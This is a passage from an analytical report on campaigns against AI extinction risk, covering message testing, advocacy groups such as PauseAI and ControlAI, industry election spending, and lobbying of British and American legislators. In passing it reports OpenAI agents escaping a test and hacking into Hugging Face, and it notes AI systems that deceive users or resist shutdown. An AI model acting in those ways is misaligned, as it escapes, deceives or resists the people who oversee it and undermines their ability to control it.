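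Most people kept the same answer, but 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. People who knew less about the subject beforehand moved more:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
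| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority also rose, from 73% to 85%. Experts appeared to move in the other direction, but only two changed their estimates, so the shift may not be meaningful.

These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their average estimate was already about 50% before it began. Some may have given higher answers afterwards because they felt the speaker expected it, even though the survey was anonymous. The study had no control group and no later survey to check whether the change lasted. It therefore can't predict how the general public would react, but it does show that a blunt warning about extinction can persuade newcomers who are willing to hear it. None of the 15 who knew only a little became less worried, as they might have if reminders of death had made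 them defensive. But people who avoid such reminders probably didn't attend.

Written arguments have had mixed results. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, and 56% became more supportive of federal regulation. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a test by the research group AI Impacts, participants estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, read one of eleven texts, including a control, and gave a new estimate. In the first round, they were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them, even though they often called the argument fairly compelling. The researchers think the counterarguments listed under each argument caused this. The same will probably happen in public debate, where opponents will supply the counterarguments.

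The most effective arguments in that test were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, for instance because people acquire catastrophic tools or change comes too fast. Arguments about dangerous new AI agents came next. The argument from expert opinion did worst, according to AI Impacts. Yet campaigners rely on it heavily. PauseAI tells its members to defer to experts, and García Martínez opens briefings by showing lawmakers the famous signatories of the extinction statement. Lawmakers may need something different from survey respondents. Famous names help protect a lawmaker who takes a public position from ridicule, while an anonymous respondent has no reputation at stake and may want an explanation.

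Besides making arguments or citing expert warnings, campaigners can work through community opinion leaders. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research going back to the 1940s which found that people often take their political views from such leaders. Some campaigners now use this approach to spread warnings about extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley, California, where people who usually make videos about romance novels, climate change or technology tips learned how to talk about rogue AI.

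### Combining the two messages

The most useful message test of 2026 combined present harms with catastrophic ones. The research firm Engagious held focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women in late July and again in August for *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which parts participants like.

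Both scripts began with familiar problems such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children. The July script then quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test and hacked into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about the incident, and many were horrified. The August groups treated catastrophic risk as a real possibility, whereas the July groups had seen it as conjecture.

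Engagious changed other parts of the script too. The August version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues had feared that such associations would make warnings seem less serious, but here they gave people a familiar way to think about a real event. The effect of this change can't be separated from that of the Hugging Face story, and participants' reactions may not last beyond the session. Still, the result fits the point in Seismic's paper that people judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example. By August 2026, campaigners had an example of AI agents escaping control.

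Participants also supported all six policies Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" in general than of these specific measures. A campaigner who wants only measures like these can probably win public approval without mentioning extinction.

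A pause or a ban on superintelligence is harder to justify by pointing to nearer harms. Either would mean giving up possible benefits, and voters worried about chatbots and children could reasonably ask why age limits or safety tests wouldn't be enough. Campaigners who want a pause or a ban need to explain the danger that requires it, even if that is a less popular way to open.

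## Who are the campaign groups, what do they ask for, and who opposes them?

Outside Australia, the groups that campaign on AI risk range from PauseAI, a network that relies heavily on volunteers, to the Future of Life Institute, which spent $46 million in 2025. Some want companies to report accidents, while others want a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Their richest opponents are AI investors and executives, whose main political network spent at least $54 million on the 2026 US midterms. A few wealthy donors pay for much of the campaigning, but it also involves real volunteers, and some groups are short of money.

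### The main groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter inspired the group's name, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), and the institute is now its largest single funder. PauseAI began with people working in their free time and became a registered foundation in February 2024.

It now has branches in 17 countries, which hold lawful demonstrations, hand out leaflets and lobby legislators. *Pull the plug*, a Guardian article reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, reports that about 100 volunteers a week signed up after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and 681 in the week of Jacob Coxon's warning. The British branch's director, Miller, says it costs about £100,000 a year to run.

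ControlAI concentrates on legislators and holds no demonstrations. It started in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI start-up, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. In 2025 it had fewer than 15 staff and briefed lawmakers in Britain, Canada and the United States. It also drafts bills and pays for advertisements that ask people to write to their representatives. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour report in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that 180,000 people subscribe to the group's emails (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). About 30,000 supporters have contacted a lawmaker, and some 2,000 have agreed to spend five minutes a week on small actions.

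The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, tries to reach governments and the public through open letters, policy work and grants. Its *Finances* page reports 2025 spending of $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other organisations and $5.8 million for media and outreach.

According to PauseAI, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started Stop AI in 2024 because PauseAI's leaders would not let them break the law at protests. Stop AI's members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares the group's approach to that of Extinction Rebellion, a British climate group known for civil disobedience.

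Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025 with Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry. The group has about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40, and an anonymous person who works in AI funds it. It disrupts industry events and organises marches that bring together people worried about extinction, jobs, art and the environment.

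Encode works on legislation. Sneha Revanur founded it as a teenager in California in 2020 to oppose biased algorithms, and it later co-sponsored SB 1047, the AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed. A newer group, Evitable, aims to organise the public against large-scale risks from AI. Its founder, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, has testified about those risks to the Canadian parliament.

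### From incident reports to a ban

New York's RAISE Act is an example of the milder demands. The version the state legislature passed applied to AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue. They would have to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state's attorney general, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. They would also have to ensure their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion.

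The table lists the main demands from mildest to strongest.

| Demand | What it would mean | A supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and incident reports | Companies publish safety plans and report serious failures | Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act |
| Independent testing | Someone other than the developer checks a model | Senator Chris Van Hollen |
| Licensing | Companies need a government permit for the most capable models | Sam Altman of OpenAI, in Senate testimony in 2023 |
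| Citizens' assemblies | Ordinary citizens meet and make binding decisions about AI | Pull the Plug |
| Conditional pause | Companies stop training more powerful models until they can do so safely | PauseAI |
| Treaty | Countries agree on limits and check that others keep to them | PauseAI |
| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody may build it | ControlAI |

The demand for a citizens' assembly is hard to classify, because an assembly could choose anything from light rules to a ban. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* notes that earlier climate and economic movements often called for such assemblies but rarely got far. Pull the Plug has since added more immediate demands. At its march in London on 5 December 2026, protesters called for tighter regulation and a pause in building data centres, according to ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues'* (2026).

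A ban on superintelligence would last longer than a pause, perhaps for ever, but it would let companies keep improving their models up to some limit. Regulators would have to decide where that limit lies, which would be difficult. PauseAI avoids some of this problem by asking companies to stop training the most powerful general systems now.

The best-known call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports going ahead.

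Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, signed the open letter calling for a ban on AI superintelligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The heads of the leading AI companies had signed the one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023, but they did not sign this letter, which asks governments to forbid what several of those companies say they are trying to build.

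The statement's page shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute had counted almost 65,000 by the end of October 2025, so about nine in ten people on that page signed within ten days of the launch. However, the institute's list of open letters gives a total of 134,015.

The text doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree or the public has consented. Under a strict reading, a sizeable minority of doubtful scientists could keep the ban in place indefinitely. Supporters may see that as an advantage, but a government drafting a law would need a clearer test.

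### Asking for what is winnable or what is sufficient

Campaigners who ask for modest rules are more likely to get them. In the September 2026 polls, independent safety standards were far more popular with Americans than a pause. Most US laws also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so a bill has to attract senators who doubt that AI could kill everyone.

Modest rules could also help bring about stronger ones. A government can't enforce a pause unless it knows which companies are training which models, and reporting rules would supply some of that information. Incident reports might persuade sceptical legislators that the danger is real. Even without a pause, testing might catch a model that would help someone make a biological weapon.

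Miotti and colleagues argue that half-measures won't prevent extinction. Any serious limit on AI would require a country to give up money and military power, so officials will always be under pressure to weaken it. Miotti and colleagues think officials will resist only if they understand that human survival depends on the limit. Experts also disagree about how to build superintelligence safely, but most can agree that it won't kill people if nobody builds it.

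ControlAI therefore stopped campaigning against deepfakes in 2024 and now talks only about extinction. Miotti and colleagues blame the failures of the environmental movement partly on its pursuit of many loosely related causes. The Seismic Foundation, by contrast, recommended that campaigners copy that breadth.

ControlAI estimates that it has about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban with $50 million a year and a 30% chance with about $500 million, though it says these numbers are mostly gut feeling. It considered six conditions, including that AI extinction risk becomes a top-ten issue in the United States and two or three other major countries. If the six were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 68% to produce the 10% estimate (0.68⁶ ≈ 0.10).

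The hardest condition to meet is probably that the United States and China join the ban, or that other countries are strong enough to deter those that don't. If that condition has a 20% chance and each of the others still has a 68% chance, the overall chance is about 3%. A ban might still be worth pursuing at those odds if nothing milder would work, but the low odds are also a good reason for other groups to seek rules that would help without a ban.

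The two strategies are closer in practice. ControlAI asks British lawmakers to sign a statement that warns of extinction and says superintelligence would compromise national security. But the statement calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", so a lawmaker who signs it hasn't promised to support a ban. The main disagreement is over whether a weak law makes a strong one more likely or lets politicians claim that they have dealt with the problem. Neither side has good evidence, and the answer may depend on whether the law creates an agency with powers that parliament can later extend.

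### Industry money in US elections

Leading the Future, the main political network opposing these groups, launched in August 2025. It works through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on US federal elections. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws such as New York's. The network's biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

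Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up a rival network called Public First (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). It has no connection with the London pollster of the same name. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. The two networks have more in common than their advertising suggests, since both support some safeguards, including for children online. They mainly disagree over whether national rules should override state laws, according to *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News).

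NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these results for the 2026 midterms:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates supported | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. In one such race, for the Senate in South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican who lost.

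The most expensive fight was over Bores, who ran in a June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Other legislators may have learned from the race that writing an AI law can bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising. The fight also hurt the network, because OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million.

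Backing a winning candidate doesn't guarantee that politician's support. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. But the industry still has an easier task in Congress than its critics, because blocking a bill takes fewer allies than passing one.

Meta planned to put $65 million into state contests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). On the other side, a new group, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million in 2026 opposing two congressional candidates, both of whom lost.

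### Would regulation cost growth or help China?

Leading the Future said in an advertisement against Bores that his AI rules would "crush innovation" and eliminate jobs in New York. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, says a national framework should increase US employment and help the country win its race with China. This reflects a reasonable concern that rules in one country slow only the companies that have to follow them. If American companies stop and Chinese ones continue, the world still gets dangerous AI, and the United States loses influence over how people build and use it.

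The strength of the argument that regulation would give China the lead depends on the rule. For a company with $100 million in revenue, publishing a safety plan and reporting accidents should cost little compared with training a leading model, and the RAISE Act as passed exempted smaller companies. Such duties alone seem unlikely to put China ahead.

Some supporters of a pause, including Miotti and colleagues, accept that a ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages. They argue that the ban has to be international, and that no government gains from winning a race to build something that kills its own citizens. This argument works only if other governments also believe superintelligence is likely to be uncontrollable. A government that expects to control it would see an agreement as a risk of falling behind or an opportunity to cheat. Campaigners who want a pause therefore need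 a way to check compliance as well as a persuasive account of the danger.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Another objection is that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful or to obtain rules that keep out competitors. In September 2026 the French AI company Mistral rejected a pause. It accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using recent security incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition, Clubic reported. President Trump went further that month, calling extinction risk a hoax.

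In France, 25.4% of people think the extinction warnings from AI laboratory employees are marketing, while 49.2% think the employees sincerely believe in the danger. Among people aged 25 to 34, the share who think the warnings are marketing rises to 34.2%.

Mistral has a point about incentives. Large companies can bear the cost of safety paperwork more easily than small ones, and a licensing system could make it harder for new companies to enter the market. When Altman proposed licences in 2023, OpenAI was already the best-known developer. But Mistral competes with the companies it accuses, so it has its own reasons to oppose their proposals.

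The accusation fits some of the facts poorly. OpenAI's president helped pay for a campaign against state AI laws, which would be odd if the company's warnings were a plan to get strict regulation. A pause would also hit the leading companies first, since they train the most powerful models, and would give rivals time to catch up. Miotti and colleagues complain that AI companies play down the risk of extinction in public. Altman, for example, talked about jobs when a senator asked whether his old warning about humanity's survival had really meant jobs.

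The marketing theory also doesn't explain why Hinton and other academics who don't run AI companies signed the call for a ban. Senator Van Hollen replied to Trump that the people building AI are worried about losing control of it, Common Dreams reported. That is a fair reply to the word "hoax", although they could be wrong. Van Hollen also alleged an implicit deal in which technology investors supported Trump in return for being allowed to do what they want with AI. The donations are public, but they don't prove such a deal.

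### Who pays for the campaign?

Critics also say that a few rich people are funding what looks like a popular movement. The advertisement against Bores made a version of this charge, saying he had the support of groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, a convicted cryptocurrency fraudster. Popular Information found this inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, a movement that Bankman-Fried funded before his arrest.

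The broader charge is partly true. Vitalik Buterin, a computer programmer who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, is by far the largest donor to the Future of Life Institute. The institute raised little money in 2025 and paid for much of its work from an endowment that includes part of his 2021 gift. The institute is also PauseAI's largest funder, and its *PauseAI US* (2026) announced a $200,000 grant to the American branch. Transformer, which reports on the movement, acknowledges that the institute funds its publisher.

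ControlAI's entry in the German Bundestag's lobby register (2026) lists one large donor for 2025, an organisation called Secure Future Research, which gave between €110,001 and €120,000. That would not cover the salaries of ControlAI's staff of nearly 15, so the entry can't include all the group's income. Pull the Plug doesn't name its funder.

Wealthy donors probably did not invent the movement, though, because its groups have struggled to raise money. In *AMA*, Elmore (2024) appealed for donations because PauseAI US had money only until the end of that year, after a major AI safety fund gave it nothing in its main round. Miller wrote that the British branch had no funding beyond June 2026. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strong safety laws, could not get money from the usual donors and was 30 days from closing, according to its director, Green-Lowe.

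Although campaign groups can pay for organisers and advertisements, hundreds of people a week offered to volunteer for PauseAI after the news of September 2026. Much of the support still seems shallow, since signing up for emails after seeing an advertisement takes little effort and only about one in 90 of ControlAI's email subscribers has agreed to act every week. Roughly 30,000 people did contact a lawmaker, however, and politicians can count those contacts.

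The campaign's opponents also rely on wealthy donors. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 elections, mostly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler.

Funding sources matter most for groups that take money from the industry they want to regulate. The Future of Life Institute refuses donations from AI companies. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that Public First Action, the non-profit in the Public First network, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic says its money can't go towards elections, but a large gift for educating the public can free other donations for campaigning. Public First Action doesn't publish its donor list, so voters can't see who else funds it.

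## How do campaigners win over legislators?

Campaigners win over legislators mainly by meeting them. In Britain, about half of the politicians who had a first meeting with ControlAI signed its statement on extinction risk, and by August 2026 more than 125 had signed. Emails from constituents produced few signatures directly. The campaign led to debates and a bill to ban superintelligence, but the government refused to support the ban. In field experiments in US state legislatures, contact from voters changed some votes, but several tests of lobbying found no effect. Those results may not apply where parties tell their members how to vote.

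### Finding constituents

By convention, British MPs deal only with their own constituents, so a campaign needs supporters all over the country. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, ControlAI has more than 200,000 people on its mailing list, about a quarter of them in Britain. That averages about 77 people for each of the 650 constituencies, though they are probably concentrated in some places.

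The group then offers them an online tool for emailing their MP. British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, or about 15 per MP. lgonza estimates that these emails alone won between five and ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The emails may also have helped indirectly. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that MPs became easier to meet as more constituents wrote to them. But colleagues were also introducing MPs to the campaign by then, so the effect of the emails is hard to isolate.

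Campaigns also train volunteers to speak to politicians. Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, runs a training programme in its methods. British volunteers can meet their MP without political connections, because most MPs hold regular surgeries, sessions where constituents can raise problems in person.

Emails and surgeries work only on politicians who have constituents. About half of the Westminster politicians who signed ControlAI's statement sit in the House of Lords, whose members don't face elections. They must have signed for other reasons, such as being persuaded or trusting a colleague who had signed.

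### The briefing and the statement

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started, so it wrote to politicians who had never heard of it. García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British politicians, held 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Politicians attended 126 of them, and only staff attended the other 14. Of the 140 briefings, 42% were with MPs, 35% with members of the Lords and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

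Briefings have to be simple because an MP's office usually has two to five staff, who cover every subject and have no time for technical papers. Many politicians were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to do so. One politician interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now suggests specific actions earlier in the meeting. Other advice is to give every party the same message, admit uncertainty and accept offers of coffee.

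ControlAI then asks the politician to sign its public statement. A signature shows other politicians that someone they know takes the issue seriously. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues to ControlAI.

By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 politicians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster. About 46 of the signatories were MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. Excluding politicians who already supported the campaign, lgonza reports that 48.5% signed after a meeting. A year earlier, ControlAI had reported that one in three did. But politicians who accept a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the invitation, so ControlAI couldn't expect to persuade half of Parliament by briefing everyone.

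The campaign's growth seems to have slowed, though García Martínez describes support as spreading faster and faster. The campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025, about a year after it began, an average of roughly eight a month. It then gained about five a month until May. In late August, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* still gave the total as "over 125". Growth may have slowed because the most receptive politicians signed first.

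lgonza compares the campaign with eight others in Britain, including these three:

| Campaign | Politicians who signed | Time taken | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, on superintelligence | 125 | 16 months | 8 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 4 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the European Union | 87 | 12 months | 7 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10 |

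ControlAI did this with about three people working on British politicians, whereas Friends of the Earth had at least 120 staff. But Friends of the Earth's campaign, the Big Ask, got the Climate Change Act of 2008 passed. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for it, and climate change was already a familiar issue. lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found, and most of the figures for ControlAI come from ControlAI itself.

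AI companies lobby ministers more than ControlAI does. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, British ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, but these meetings give the industry access to the people who decide which bills the government introduces, a power most of the politicians ControlAI briefed don't have.

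### The letter about Google DeepMind

In 2025, PauseAI asked British politicians for something narrower, to sign an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise about safety. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google had promised to publish information about how it tests its most capable models for severe risks. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but published the accompanying safety document weeks later. TIME reported in August that 60 British parliamentarians had signed the letter.

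The letter asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to say when it would publish safety reports, and to name the governments and outside organisations that test each model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The letter brought publicity but created no legal duty, because those commitments were voluntary.

A politician could sign this letter without believing that AI might cause extinction, because it was about whether a company had kept its word. The letter also gave PauseAI a reason to contact politicians who might later do more. On 10 December 2025, an MP opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the second debating chamber of the Commons, and thanked two people from PauseAI for their help in preparing, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), which republishes parliamentary records.

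### Debates and bills in Britain

The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, opened the second by thanking ControlAI for its support and urging the government to seek an international moratorium. He pointed out that countries had agreed to limit nuclear weapons during the Cold War and later to ban chemical weapons.

The debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026) shows that politicians can agree that AI is dangerous but still reject a moratorium as impractical. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, agreed that the danger was real and called a moratorium highly desirable, but thought it impossible in the short term because the Trump administration would obstruct it. Lord Tarassenko, an independent, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He suggested that the government consider forcing companies to open their models to the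 AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests them under voluntary agreements.

The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems and that the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). She would not say whether the government planned to legislate.

The campaign's supporters then tried to change the law. In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI had helped draft the amendment, which would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reported that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed a similar "kill switch" in the Lords. The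 government rejected the idea, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, also drafted by ControlAI. It would make breaking the ban a crime punishable by large fines or prison, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get around the human authorities responsible.

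This definition avoids measuring a machine's intelligence, but regulators might not know whether a system has this ability until someone has built it. The bill therefore also lets the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to superintelligence. Much of the bill's effect would depend on how broadly ministers interpreted "precursors".

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and to pursue an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), but it left open the possibility of narrower measures against threats to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't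 back ban on superintelligent AI*).

The bill had little chance without government support, because Sobel had used a procedure that lets an MP make a short speech for a new law, and few such bills get enough parliamentary time to pass. But it put a ban on Parliament's agenda and forced the government to take a position. The campaign also secured a debate on 19 November through Ben Lake, a Welsh MP who had signed ControlAI's statement. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes it as the first on the subject in the main Commons chamber.

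### What changed the prime minister's mind?

On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point because systems might soon improve themselves without human control. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of Britain's G20 agenda. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists what he wants countries to agree on, including human control of AI, prompt reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers.

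Burnham partly met the request in the September letter by promising to use the G20 presidency to seek an agreement. But he didn't propose banning superintelligence, and he asked companies to be transparent without announcing a law that would require it. ControlAI's statement calls for binding regulation, so its main demand remained unmet.

The campaign probably wasn't the main cause of Andy Burnham's change of mind. Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) attributed it to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the AI Security Institute, which Burnham had received the day before he spoke. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, says that many of the principles had appeared two weeks earlier in a report by the committee Byrne chairs.

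Still, ControlAI may have influenced which options were ready when Burnham started paying attention. By then, more than 70 politicians had asked him to use the G20 presidency, and someone in his office had probably noticed. But the G20 was an obvious choice for a country about to lead it, and the evidence can't show whether he would have chosen it anyway.

### The American effort

In the United States, ControlAI had the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff, who briefed 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. lgonza's figures imply that the mailing list has about 345 people in each congressional district, several times as many as in each British constituency. But an American district has about seven times as many residents, so supporters are a smaller share of the population.

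Congress doesn't publish how many messages its members receive about AI, so it is hard to compare AI with other issues. On one website that lets voters co-sign requests to candidates, a request to pass Senator Bernie Sanders's superintelligence bill had 833 signatures by mid-October 2026, according to Amendment's *Pass the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. That is about two per congressional district, too few for a candidate to notice.

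Campaigners had more success in attracting famous politicians. On 15 September, Sanders and Steve Bannon headlined the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where lawmakers, technologists and industry insiders called for a stronger response to AI. Sanders complained that the public had been given "virtually no input" into the AI revolution, Common Dreams reported. The event showed that people on the left and the populist right could appear together at an event about AI, but it had no power to make policy.

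Sanders formally introduced his bill in the Senate on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the House the next day. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains what the House bill would do:

- It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.
- It would stop companies from training or modifying advanced AI systems until the department had staff and safety rules in place. A system would generally count as advanced if its training used at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the department would adjust each year.
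- It would ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for people who recklessly broke certain rules.

According to Miotti in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI had shared a different draft bill with congressional offices of both parties, one that would ban superintelligence but let other AI development continue. Such a bill might attract lawmakers who worry about falling behind China.

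Both introduced bills went to committees, and neither has become law. If they haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, they will expire and supporters would have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in the midterms, including 56 of the 100 Senate seats. That is four short of the 60 votes most bills need, and Trump, who opposes the idea, could veto anything that passed.

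Democrats may hold more hearings on AI, but they disagree about who should run them. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel in the House because it would take work away from their own committees.

### Do messages from voters change votes?

Researchers test whether messages change votes by choosing at random which legislators to contact. Counting the legislators who received messages and then voted as asked would be misleading, because people often write to legislators who already agree with them.

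*Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (Bergan 2009) tested the effect of emailing legislators about a bill to restrict smoking in New Hampshire. Supporters of the bill emailed a randomly chosen group of state legislators but not the others. The emails raised support in a key vote by roughly 20 percentage points.

In *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015), constituents phoned randomly chosen Michigan legislators about a bill against bullying in schools, which made those legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. This is the closest thing to a replication of the New Hampshire result, though the state, issue and type of contact were different.

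The size of the effect is uncertain because state legislatures are small, with 148 seats in Michigan's. If half of those 148 legislators supported a bill and researchers split them at random into two equal groups, support in the two groups could easily differ by up to 16 percentage points by chance. Adjusting for each legislator's party makes the estimate more precise, but the true effect of the calls could still be much smaller or larger than 12 points.

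Messages may work partly by telling legislators what voters want. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico in 2008 about the governor's plan for spending a budget surplus. They sent half of the 70 members of the state's lower house the results for their own districts. Those members were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. Sharing poll results could help those campaigning for AI safety rules, which most voters support, but it could also show legislators that a pause is less popular.

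Later attempts to inform legislators were less successful. Kalla and Porter (2021) invited 2,346 US legislators to look at data on their constituents' opinions. Only 11% did, and they became no better at judging what their constituents thought. Butler and Nickerson had instead measured votes on one imminent decision. Legislators may use opinion data about a vote they are about to cast but ignore general polling.

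*The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four field experiments in two state legislatures that found no effect of direct lobbying on legislators' behaviour. This matters for ControlAI because its method relies on meetings. About half of the politicians signed after a briefing, but there was no randomly chosen comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have signed after receiving only an email.

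Better evidence supports the idea that politicians influence each other. Zelizer (2019), in *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, gave policy information to randomly chosen members of a state legislature and found evidence that legislators took cues from colleagues who shared their offices. García Martínez describes something similar in Britain, where supporters brought in their colleagues.

Known campaign donors also get more access to senior officials. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The group told a randomly chosen subset of the offices that these members were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices had been told.

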